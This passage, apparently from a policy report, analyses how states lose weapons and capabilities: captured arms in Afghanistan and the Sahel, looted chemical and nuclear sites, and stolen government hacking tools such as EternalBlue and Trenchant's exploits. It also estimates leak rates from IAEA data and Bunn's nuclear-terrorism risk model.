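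The half million missing items are not a count of American guns held by militants. The Pentagon counted fewer than 320,000 American-supplied weapons of every kind, so the million items must include other equipment and probably older arms. Local Taliban commanders may also have some of the missing items and never have registered them.

The evidence is firmer for smaller numbers of weapons. United Nations monitors reported in 2025 that the Pakistani Taliban (TTP), who are fighting Pakistan's government, had access to captured weapons. A Washington Post investigation that year examined arms that Pakistan had seized from militants, and the American military confirmed that it had supplied 63 of them to Afghan forces. According to Dawn's *50 per cent of US weapons lost, sold or smuggled to militants*, the investigation also found American weapons from Afghanistan among those that gunmen used to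 hijack the Jaffar Express, a Pakistani passenger train. Serial numbers show where guns were first supplied but not when they were diverted, so some of these guns may have left Afghan units before 2021, through sale or capture. Conflict Armament Research's *Illicit weapons in Afghanistan* describes more than 1,600 weapons that Afghan forces seized from the Taliban and other groups between 2019 and 2021.

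The dispute has continued through 2026. The Friday Times' *How Have US Leftover Weapons In Afghanistan Enabled Terrorism In Pakistan?* (2026), an analysis in a Pakistani weekly, argues that the weapons have strengthened both the TTP and the separatist Balochistan Liberation Army. The Taliban point to smuggling in the other direction. Xinhua's *Afghan forces thwart cross-border arms smuggling, seize 24 assault rifles* (2026) reported that in August Taliban forces seized 24 rifles entering from a neighbouring country at the Torkham crossing on the Pakistani border. Geo News' *Pakistan dismisses Afghan Taliban claim of weapons smuggling as 'frivolous'* (2026) reported that Pakistan rejected a Taliban claim about weapons smuggling a week later. Each government has a motive to blame the other. American serial-number checks are better evidence than either side's statements, but they cover only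 the guns that Pakistan chose to show.

### Raids in the Sahel and around Lake Chad

Armed groups also take weapons from armies that are still fighting. Hamer, an investigator for Conflict Armament Research, writes that insurgents regularly overrun garrisons in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad and Nigeria and take what they find. Her organization examined weapons seized in south-eastern Niger from insurgents linked to Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group. At least 17 percent had come from the stockpiles of Chad, Niger and Nigeria. More than 23 percent of the ammunition had come from Nigerian stocks alone, according to *Lake Chad*, an article in the Nigerian publication HumAngle.

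These are minimum figures, because investigators could not trace every item. Weapons left over from older wars may account for up to half of those circulating illegally across the Sahel, so raids are probably not the main source of guns overall. Raids matter more as a source of recent military weapons and ammunition. Captured arms also cross borders, and Malian army weapons have turned up with insurgents in Burkina Faso, while weapons from Burkina Faso's arsenal have turned up in Mali.

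Islamic State West Africa Province, Boko Haram's rival, drives captured pickup trucks. It strips some captured armoured vehicles that it cannot keep running and uses the plates to build its own. The Nigerian military seized one of these homemade vehicles, which had armour from a French-made scout car.

### The share of leaks due to capture

Conflict Armament Research counted 321 captures, or 30 percent of the 1,072 diversion cases with a known point of loss. Some secondary accounts misstate this as 30 percent of 321 cases.

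Capture's share depends heavily on what is counted. Captures involved a quarter of the weapons in those cases but less than 2 percent of the ammunition, because a few state-sponsored supplies included very large numbers of cartridges. In another 113 cases, investigators found the item in the country that had lawfully imported it but did not know how it had been lost. The organisation thinks the most likely explanation is battlefield capture or poor storage. If all 113 were captures, captures would account for about 40 percent of cases. The study dates from 2018, so it does not cover the collapse of Afghanistan's government in 2021.

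### Captured chemical and nuclear sites

In June 2014 Islamic State also seized the Muthanna complex, north-west of Baghdad, where Iraq had made most of its chemical weapons in the 1980s. United Nations inspectors had destroyed the usable stock in the 1990s and left contaminated remnants in sealed bunkers. Iraq told the United Nations that the remnants included about 2,500 old rockets once filled with sarin. American officials said that the site held no intact chemical weapons and that moving the material safely would be very difficult. Iraqi forces later retook the complex, and there is no confirmed case of the group using anything from it.

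Islamic State made the chemical weapons it used, using laboratories and trained people in Mosul, so capturing a functioning city helped it more than capturing an abandoned weapons plant. International investigators held it responsible for a mustard gas attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Its chemical attacks killed far fewer people than its bombs and guns.

Syria's remaining stock was potentially more dangerous. Bashar al-Assad's government gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material after 2013, but inspectors believed it had hidden some. In December 2024 the government fell to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the successor to Jabhat al-Nusra, which had displayed captured American missiles in 2015. The inspectors later estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the old programme. The new authorities promised to cooperate and let inspectors in from March 2025. As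 a new government, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham wants recognition and has much to lose, so it is probably a safer holder of any remaining material than it would have been as an insurgent group. Looters and unemployed weapons specialists do not have the same incentives, and outsiders still did not know how much material was left.

Nuclear material taken from state sites has mostly been of little use to the people who took it. In 2003 looters at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site, emptied uranium compounds out of barrels to use the barrels for water. In 2023 about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium disappeared from a site in southern Libya. Local forces said they had found the drums near the Chadian border and suggested that the thieves had mistaken them for weapons. Islamic State took about 40 kg of uranium compounds from Mosul University, but the IAEA judged that the material posed no significant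 risk.

The group also controlled Mosul for three years while two radiotherapy machines containing cobalt-60, a strongly radioactive metal, were in storage there. Iraqi forces found them untouched in 2017. Nobody knows whether the group's fighters overlooked the machines, feared the radiation or saw no use for them.

Fighters have made little use of captured chemical stores, mainly because inspectors had usually removed the most dangerous material before the site fell. The fighters had also often captured plenty of explosives, which they already knew how to use. Neither factor would offer much protection if a state collapsed with fresh chemical weapons in its bunkers. The closest case is Libya, where rebels found mustard gas shells in 2011 that Gaddafi had never declared. They guarded the shells and called in inspectors, but they had NATO's support and wanted to keep it.

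### Limiting what a collapse gives away

Keeping fewer weapons in places that might fall is the most reliable protection, because it does not depend on anyone acting well during a defeat. In Afghanistan, removing the surplus that SIGAR identified in 2014 would have cut the weapons captured in 2021 by up to a third, if all of it was still there that year. However, a garrison with a small store can run out of ammunition under attack before help arrives. The Federation of American Scientists applies the same idea to whole countries. It doubts that any army could have secured every depot in Iraq, and argues that exporters should keep MANPADS away from unstable governments.

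Destroying weapons before leaving works well for an army's own equipment, as the Americans showed at Kabul airport, but it is much harder with an ally's. The United States could not have blown up the Afghan army's rifles while asking that army to keep fighting. In December 2024, Israeli forces carried out about 480 strikes in two days on what Assad's army had left behind, and Israel said it had destroyed most of Syria's strategic weapons. Bombing can destroy ships, aircraft and large depots, but not rifles that people have already carried home, and at a chemical site it can spread contamination and destroy evidence.

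In Iraq, a buyback that began soon after the looting cost far less per missile than the CIA had offered for Stingers in the 1990s. The occupation authority collected 317 MANPADS between May and October 2003. One Iraqi had bought more than 200 of them from other people and resold them to American soldiers for $250 each. The low price suggests that it helps to start buying early, when looters have plenty of missiles and few other buyers. But 4,000 were still missing a year later, so the programme had recovered only a small share of the looted missiles.

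Storing a weapon's essential parts separately can make a captured depot much less useful, as Libya's SA-24s suggest. When a whole country falls, though, the captors may take both stores, so one part has to be kept out of their reach. Afghanistan's aircraft had that protection by accident, because they were maintained by foreign contractors who could leave. But the contractors began leaving months before the Taliban reached Kabul, and the Afghan air force struggled to keep its aircraft flying when Afghan soldiers most needed them.

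## Government hacking tools that were stolen and reused

A government may never learn that someone has copied one of its zero-day exploits, because the original is still there, and the thief can sell the copy to multiple customers. By contrast, the Afghan army knew its weapons were gone when the Taliban overran a depot.

The owner of a stolen exploit can tell the software's maker about the flaw it uses, a remedy the CIA lacked when it tried to buy back its Stinger missiles. The maker then issues a patch, and the exploit stops working against every machine that installs the patch, no matter who has the exploit. This means the owner also loses the use of its own tool against those machines.

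An exploit can also leak without being stolen, because using it sends it to the target's computer, where a careful victim may record it. Symantec, an American security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of US National Security Agency (NSA) tools by March 2016, months before anyone published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

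### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a set of hacking tools online and offered to auction more. It said they came from the Equation Group. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had given that name to a hacking team that most researchers believed was part of the NSA. The American government has never publicly confirmed the theft, but the evidence for it is strong. Former NSA staff told reporters that the tools were genuine, and an identifying code in the files matched one in a classified manual that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken in 2013. Cisco, which makes network equipment, confirmed that one tool used a flaw in its products that it had not known about.

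The newest files dated from 2013, so the thieves may have held them for three years. Hardly anyone bid in the group's auction. In January 2017 the group listed tools for attacking Microsoft Windows, and on 14 April it gave many of them away. One, EternalBlue, worked against several widely used versions of Windows. According to The Washington Post, the NSA had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March, a month before the group published the tool.

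Nobody has established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files, though many American officials and researchers suspect Russian intelligence. Investigators found two insiders who had taken NSA material home, but no public evidence connects either man to the Shadow Brokers. Harold Martin, a contractor, had hoarded about 50 terabytes of files over two decades. He received nine years in prison, though prosecutors never alleged that he had passed anything on. Nghia Hoang Pho, an employee in the NSA's hacking unit, kept secret material on a home computer that ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had reached the files through that software. Kaspersky denied helping the hackers and said its program had collected the files because it detected them as malware. Pho received five and a half years in prison.

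If a foreign intelligence service did steal the tools, the theft moved them from one state to another. Publication then made them available to anyone with an internet connection. Criminals soon used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but two governments caused the worst damage.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. It locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a way to switch it off. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The ransoms brought in only about $140,000.

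Estimates of the worldwide loss from WannaCry range from $4 billion to $8 billion, but they come from risk-modelling firms, not from recorded costs. The British health department's figure for its own costs, £92 million, has a clearer basis, and about four-fifths of it was for restoring computers afterwards. In December 2017 the United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack, and American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer. North Korea denied involvement.

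NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like another ransom program, but its victims could not recover their files, which suggests its makers wanted to destroy data. It started in Ukraine and spread through the networks of international firms that did business there. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Three of the largest reported losses, at the drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and Maersk, come to about $1.6 billion, so most of the White House figure comes from losses that nobody has itemised in public. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its intelligence officers. Russia denied responsibility.

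The theft from the NSA does not account for all of the $10 billion in damage attributed to NotPetya. NotPetya used two of the stolen tools, but it could also spread without exploiting any flaw the patch fixed, and its makers could have launched some version of it without those tools. WannaCry depended much more heavily on EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools.

### Why the patch did not prevent the attacks

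Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. The health service's computing agency had sent out warnings in March and April to install it. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, found that the affected organisations were running versions of Windows that were either unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Kaspersky found that about 98 percent of the infected computers it could see were running Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had already patched. Old software nevertheless attracted most of the blame, and Microsoft took the unusual step of issuing a patch for the long-retired Windows XP.

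Large organisations often have reasons to delay installing patches. A patch can break a program they rely on, a hospital scanner may run on a computer that only the manufacturer is allowed to change, and some organisations don't know which machines they own. The people who delay also suffer only part of the harm, because an infected computer attacks others.

NotPetya could enter a network through one unpatched computer and then take over patched machines as well. Maersk told its investors that the updates it had installed had not been an effective protection. A network with 99 percent of its computers patched could therefore be nearly as exposed to this kind of program as one with none patched.

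The patch still helped a great deal. If the NSA had not warned Microsoft, every Windows computer with the flaw would have been open to attack when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and Microsoft would have had to write the fix during the attacks.

### The CIA's Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began releasing files on the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Prosecutors said that Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer who had fallen out with his managers, had copied them from the agency's network in April 2016. Schulte had been an administrator of the system that held the tools, and he restored some of his own access after his managers reduced it. He denied the theft. A first jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

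The CIA learned from WikiLeaks that its hacking tools had been stolen, nearly a year after the theft. An internal task force concluded in October 2017 that if the thief had quietly given the files to another state, the agency might still not have known. The task force could not tell how much the thief, Joshua Schulte, had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The Luch institute in Podolsk did not know how much uranium it had lost either, but it could have found out by weighing what was left. The CIA could not do the equivalent, because copying files leaves the originals in place. Staff had shared administrators' passwords, the agency had no effective controls on portable drives, and it had not kept most of its sensitive tools separate from one another.

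Vault 7 did much less visible harm than the Shadow Brokers' release, probably because WikiLeaks published mainly documents and held back most of the working code. Anyone who wanted to use a tool described in them still had to build it. The CIA nevertheless lost the use of many tools, because security companies could now recognise them.

### The manager at Trenchant

Governments buy some of their exploits from private firms because, as Uren (2025) explains in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, a single agency cannot supply everyone. The NSA wants tools that stay secret for years, so it is reluctant to lend them to the FBI, which may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies lack the staff to build their own. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits to the United States and its closest intelligence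 allies.

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, had joined one of Trenchant's predecessor firms by 2016. In April 2022 he wrote to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, under the name John Taylor. Over the next three years he sold the broker eight exploit components. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes a written contract for each sale, with an initial payment and then regular payments for support.

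The broker made those support payments because a patch can make an exploit useless overnight. In one case it paid $10,000 a month for updates that would keep the tools working. The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million in all, and he had received about $1.3 million when the FBI caught him. Smirnov had no buyer lined up for his uranium, but Williams could easily find one because Operation Zero advertised its prices on social media. In September 2023 it offered up to $20 million for some mobile phone exploits.

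*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zetter Zero Day, draws largely on court papers to explain how Williams escaped notice. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which protects against outside hackers but not against staff. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see all the tools and all the records of who had done what. He copied the code onto a portable drive.

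In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of the company's code. Trenchant had its new general manager, Williams, supervise the person running the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no network breach, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected a device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer whom the company suspected of leaking Chrome exploits. Trenchant later fired the developer, who said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame.

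Smirnov had done the accounts for the uranium he stole, and Ivins, according to the FBI, had helped to analyse his own anthrax. Trenchant made the same mistake with Williams, who was more senior. Camp argued that requiring a second person's approval would have stopped Smirnov. Requiring it for every copy might have stopped Williams too, but only if the second person did not work for him.

The FBI ran its own investigation and interviewed Williams in July 2025, days after he had delivered the last of the eight tools. He told the agents that the culprit was most likely an insider with a portable drive. In August they showed him his contracts, the receipts for his cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. The public record does not show how the agents first connected John Taylor to him, but the inquiry began because the code appeared on the market,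 not because of an alarm at Trenchant. By then he had been stealing for two and a half years.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors cited a $35 million loss, a figure that began as his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. The court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent company $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors accused neither company of wrongdoing.

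His lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could have sold to any customer without government permission. If that is right, the state had only loose control over them, and the theft looks more like a theft from an ordinary company. The Justice Department says the tools were meant only for the American government and selected allies. Either way, those governments were relying on the firm to keep the tools secure.

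The harm to people outside the firm is harder to establish. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams recognised his own code in use by a South Korean broker and kept selling. American officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom they have not named. Prosecutors have not said which software the tools attacked, so outsiders cannot tell whether its makers have fixed the flaws.

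### Coruna's three known users

Google's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, describes an iPhone hacking kit that passed between three very different users within a year. The title is the developers' own name for the kit. That name came to light because criminals carelessly deployed a version with the internal names still readable. The kit contained 23 exploits and worked on versions of the iPhone's operating system released between September 2019 and December 2023.

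Google first captured parts of the iPhone-hacking toolkit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against selected iPhone users in Ukraine. By the end of the year, a China-based criminal group was using it on a very large number of fake Chinese financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable phone. The toolkit may have affected tens of thousands of devices, according to a WIRED report summarised in Slashdot's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit Is Now In the Hands of*.

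The criminals did not need the skill to build such a kit, because they attached their own program for stealing money to exploits that somebody else had written. Google noticed that some comments in the criminals' program read as if an AI model had written them. With biological weapons, by contrast, the buyer of a sample would still have needed years of practice.

Google gives the order of the three users but says it is unclear how the kit got from one to the next. It suggests there is an active market in second-hand exploits. Resale is the simplest explanation, though the Russian group might instead have captured a copy from an attack, as the Chinese group may have done with the NSA's tools.

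Google takes no position on who built Coruna. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Both knew the company's iPhone tools, but they spoke anonymously, and L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the security firm iVerify, judged from the code that an American origin was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

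Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna's code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had targeted Kaspersky employees' iPhones and that Russian officials blamed on the NSA. It concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the same framework and that one author had written the core exploits in both. Kaspersky has a stake in the question as a Russian company and a victim, but it does not say who made the tools, and other researchers can check its comparison.

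Nobody has shown that Williams sold Coruna. The dates would allow it, since Kaspersky found that the kit supports Apple hardware released in late 2023, midway through his sales. His buyer also served the Russian government. But prosecutors have not identified the eight tools he sold, and Google first saw the kit with a surveillance company's customer, not with a Russian group. If that company was Trenchant, the customer may have had the kit lawfully before it leaked. If it was another firm, the kit had probably leaked already.

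Patching limited the damage here too. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw Coruna, Apple fixed one of the main flaws the kit exploits. Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS, and it stops if the owner has turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts what an iPhone can do. Its victims were people with old software. The kit was no longer much use against careful targets, but it was still useful to criminals who wanted to attack large numbers of careless people. Two weeks later Google reported that several groups had adopted a second set of iPhone exploits, called DarkSword.

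### Deciding which flaws to disclose

American agencies that find a new security flaw are supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where officials from several departments weigh its value for spying against the risk to the public. The White House published the rules in November 2017, after WannaCry and NotPetya. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to a headline about its first public report, which Zetter Zero Day links to. It did not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot judge how cautious the process is.

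The case for keeping a flaw rests partly on how rarely anyone else finds it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied more than 200 exploits in 2017 and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. Outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within five years is

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵ ≈ 25 percent

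An agency might accept those odds for a valuable tool, but they don't include the risk of theft. If there were also a 3 percent chance each year that somebody would steal the exploit, the figure would rise to about 36 percent. The 3 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate. Unlike someone who discovers a flaw independently, a thief who gets into the store takes many exploits at once, as the Shadow Brokers did. The risk of keeping one more flaw therefore depends on how well the agency guards all of them.

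The review may miss flaws that agencies buy from contractors, because its rules allow agreements with outside partners to restrict what the government may disclose. Disclosure rules in other countries can also add to a government's stockpile. China has required researchers to report flaws to the state since 2021, and Uren notes that Russian lawmakers were working on a similar bill that would send reports to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

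Once an agency knows its hacking tools have been stolen, it should reconsider keeping the vulnerabilities they exploit secret, because it can no longer count on being the only holder. The NSA's warning to Microsoft is the best example of an agency disclosing a flaw after a theft so that it could be fixed. The patch came seven months after the Shadow Brokers' first post, and an earlier warning would have protected more people. If an agency doesn't notice the theft, as happened at the CIA, nothing prompts it to warn the vendor.

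### Prosecution and sanctions

Prosecutors have been fairly successful against insiders whom investigators could identify, convicting Williams, Schulte, Martin and Pho. They have had much less success with the people who receive the tools. Nobody has faced charges for the Shadow Brokers' releases, and the North Korean and Russian officers accused over WannaCry and NotPetya remain out of reach. The threat of arrest does not always deter insiders, either. Williams signed his last contract knowing that the FBI was investigating.

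On the day of his sentencing, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. One of them, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the sanctions as the first enforcement of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a US law against the theft of trade secrets by foreigners.

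Sanctions freeze any assets a broker has in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. They may deter some Western sellers and make it harder to move money through exchanges that want American business. But Operation Zero sells mainly to Russia and other countries outside NATO, which have no reason to stop buying, and the sanctions do not affect copies already sold. Its top advertised price was about 26 times the roughly $775,000 that Williams earned from Trenchant in 2024, so employers cannot remove the temptation by raising pay.

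## How often leaks happen, and what the record can show

At least three holders of government hacking tools have lost them to thieves since about 2013: the NSA, the CIA and the contractor Trenchant. The leak rate depends heavily on what this count is divided by, and nobody outside government knows how many agencies and firms hold such tools. If ten do, three losses in about twelve years is a terrible record, but if 300 do, it is a fairly good one.

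### What to divide by

Governments can use a yearly rate to estimate how often they will have to deal with a leak. Zaitseva's database of nuclear trafficking lists 29 thefts of fissile material from 1991 to 1999, or about three a year.

A plant manager needs to know the rate of theft per site. In 1998 the American security programme covered 53 sites in the former Soviet Union. If all 29 thefts had come from those sites, each would have averaged about a 6 percent chance of a theft per year, or one theft every 16 years. A manager could have worked a whole career without a theft even though the region had about three a year.

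Excluding the two disputed cases, the known thefts of bomb material total under 18 kg. Soviet plants made at least 1,200 tonnes of HEU, so the thefts amount to at most 15 grams per tonne. But tonnage is a poor guide to the danger, as *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) points out. Once a site holds enough for about ten bombs, adding to its stock hardly raises the risk, because a thief needs only enough for one.

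Bunn also objects to treating every site as equally likely to lose material. Only a few groups want a bomb, they make only a few attempts, and they look for the weakest site they can reach. One badly guarded site can therefore add much more risk than ten well-guarded ones. He prefers to estimate the chance of success per attempt. That figure is the most useful for planning security but the hardest to observe, because a failed attempt and a perfect theft can both go unnoticed.

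The natural way to count leaks from captured arsenals is by army collapses. Armies collapsed in Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011, Mosul in 2014, Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024, and each time large numbers of conventional weapons left state control. That is about one collapse every four or five years. Because a collapse makes a leak nearly certain, forecasting these leaks mostly means forecasting which governments will fall.

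### What the IAEA counts

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database has the longest run of official figures on any kind of leak. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, an average of 140 a year. Of these, 359 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, an average of 11 a year. There were fewer linked cases in 2023 and 2024. States reported 168 incidents in 2023, of which six were probably linked, according to the IAEA (2024). They reported 147 in 2024, of which the IAEA judged that three were probably linked.

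Even most of the linked cases did not involve bomb material. They include scams, because a scam may be evidence that somebody wants to buy or sell radioactive material. The IAEA (2019) counted 285 linked cases by the end of 2018, of which 12 involved HEU and two involved plutonium. Together, the HEU and plutonium cases made up about one linked case in 20, or roughly one every two years. Another 18 incidents involved HEU but had no malicious purpose, and since 2009 some scrapyards have received metal contaminated with enriched uranium.

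The database also contains 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55 percent took place during authorised transport, and nearly 70 percent over the past decade. Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, which thieves may take for its resale or scrap value. Few had belonged to a state's weapons programme, so few of these thefts were leaks of a state capability.

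Press reports differ on how much of the material stolen in transit is still missing. The IAEA announced that more than 59 percent was missing and gave a figure of about 400 incidents, and ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) gives 400 as the number of unrecovered cases. But 55 percent of the 730 thefts happened in transit, which is about 400, so 400 must be the total number of thefts in transit. About 240 of those would then be unrecovered.

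Nuclear News reports an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments of radioactive material a year. These 400 thefts in 33 years average about 12 a year. If there had always been 20 million shipments a year, thefts would have affected fewer than one in a million. The risk per hour is probably still much higher in transit than in storage, because a source spends little of its life in transit.

An unrecovered radioactive source is usually less alarming than it sounds. The IAEA found that authorities recover most of the stronger sources, those in the top three of its five danger categories, because they search hard for them. For most of the weaker ones, no follow-up report confirms a recovery, so the source could still be missing or the report may never have been sent. A summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows the same pattern for 2024. Of that year's 20 thefts, 18 involved weak industrial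 sources, ten of which were still missing, and authorities had recovered the sources from the other two thefts. The picture was worse in the 2000s. Nuclear Engineering International's *Lost nuclear materials increasingly not recovered* put recoveries at 34 percent of the materials reported lost or stolen from 1995 to 2007, and at 25 percent from 2004 to 2007. The missing items then included dangerous sources.

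Reporting to the database is voluntary. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, notes that no state has a legal duty to report even its most dangerous losses and that reporting practices vary widely. In 2025 only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents. They reported 236, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports about earlier events. A jump in 2006 and 2007 came from a change in how one state reported. Between 2003 and 2005, reports of stray material rose as governments and scrapyards installed more radiation detectors. The totals therefore don't show whether a rise reflects worse custody or better detection.

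### Missile attacks on civilian aircraft

Harm is easier to count than theft, because an airline crash is hard to hide. The US State Department said in 2011 that shoulder-fired missiles had hit about 40 civilian aircraft since the 1970s, or roughly one a year. About 28 of them crashed, killing more than 800 people.

The total of 40 covers every kind of civilian aircraft, and most of the attacks took place in or near war zones. In 1978 and 1979, for example, guerrillas shot down two airliners in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted only attacks on large jet airliners and found six by the end of 2003, two of which killed everyone on board. The six included the missiles that missed an airliner leaving Mombasa in 2002 and the one that damaged a cargo plane over Baghdad a year later. A passenger flying between peaceful countries faced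 a much smaller risk than the total suggests.

In 2004 American military intelligence estimated that 6,000 of these missiles were on the black market. If one hit a civilian aircraft each year, the annual rate would be about one in 6,000. But some of the missiles no longer worked, and many belonged to fighters who were saving them for military aircraft. The average is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a particular missile, which depends mostly on who holds it. It is also impossible to work out how often attacks succeed, because a missile that misses may leave no trace and go unreported.

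### Thefts that nobody noticed

The main evidence of bomb material leaking is what police have seized. The number of seizures depends on how many thefts occur and on the chance that the authorities catch the thief, which changes with the number of stings they run. Ten seizures could mean 20 thefts if they catch half the thieves, or 100 if they catch a tenth.

The chance of catching a thief was probably low in the 1990s. Of the 13 largest cases in Zaitseva's review, only two were discovered because somebody found stock missing. Others were discovered through an informer, a sting, a chance arrest or a suspicious colleague, all of which a careful thief might have avoided.

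The seized cases are also a biased sample. When Bunn wrote in 2006, none of the known cases seemed to have come close to a sale to a real buyer, and he warned that this might be because competent thieves with connections do not get caught. He argued that if the bias is modest, the known cases show that finding a buyer is a major obstacle. Nobody has measured the bias. According to Physics Today, the IAEA said again with its 2026 figures that it does not know how many sales have succeeded.

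The experience of known buyers provides a partial check. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to buy nuclear weapons or material, and neither is known to have succeeded, despite Aum's wealth and its following in Russia. If large amounts of stolen HEU had been on sale, at least one of these groups would probably have found some. This evidence covers only two buyers, but it doesn't depend on how well police detected trafficking.

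Large seizures have become rarer. Governments confirmed three of a kilogram or more in 1994 and 1995 and none in the next 30 years. Physics Today puts the last one in 1994, probably because the IAEA dates the Moscow case differently. The number of thefts may not have fallen as much.

### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Bunn's 2006 article starts from terrorists' attempts instead of thefts. His model multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the steps before it, as in the chain from a leak to its harm.

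Bunn assumes that two groups in the world are determined and capable enough to have some chance of getting a bomb, and that each has a 0.3 chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That gives an expected 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 attempts a year, or one every 20 months on average. A group can try to acquire a weapon or its material in four ways, and he assigns each a share of the attempts and a chance of success.

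| Way of acquiring a weapon or material | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **All four** | **1.0** | | **0.20** |

One attempt in five therefore succeeds in acquiring a weapon or material. The group then has a 0.4 chance of turning what it has into a working bomb and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it, which together make 0.28. The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is

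0.20 × 0.28 = 0.056

One line of the printed article gives the state's chance of success as 0.5 instead of 0.05. Bunn must have used 0.05, because his result was 5.6 percent per attempt, and 0.5 would give about 8 percent.

With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034

and over ten years it is

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29

Bunn put the cost of such an attack at $4 trillion, which makes the expected loss $1.17 trillion a decade. A 2005 poll of security experts by Senator Richard Lugar also averaged 29 percent, which Bunn called a coincidence. The poll covered any nuclear attack, including one by a state.

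The inputs vary in quality. Bunn knew of three to six attempts by terrorist groups over the previous 15 years. If there were two groups for most of that time, each made an attempt in 10 to 20 percent of years. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. The lower figures would give a ten-year probability of 11 to 21 percent. He also thought his share for state supply might be too high, since there was no historical evidence of such an attempt. But some research reactors with HEU had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence, so a raid on the weakest sites might succeed more often than one time in five. The figures for making and delivering a bomb are judgements, because no group is known to have got that far.

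The result is very sensitive to these judgements. Halving the chance of success for each of the four ways, and the chance of making a working bomb, cuts the probability per attempt by three quarters, to 0.014. The yearly probability falls to 0.8 percent and the ten-year probability to 8 percent. Many readers would find the halved inputs as believable as the originals.

### Twenty years without an attack

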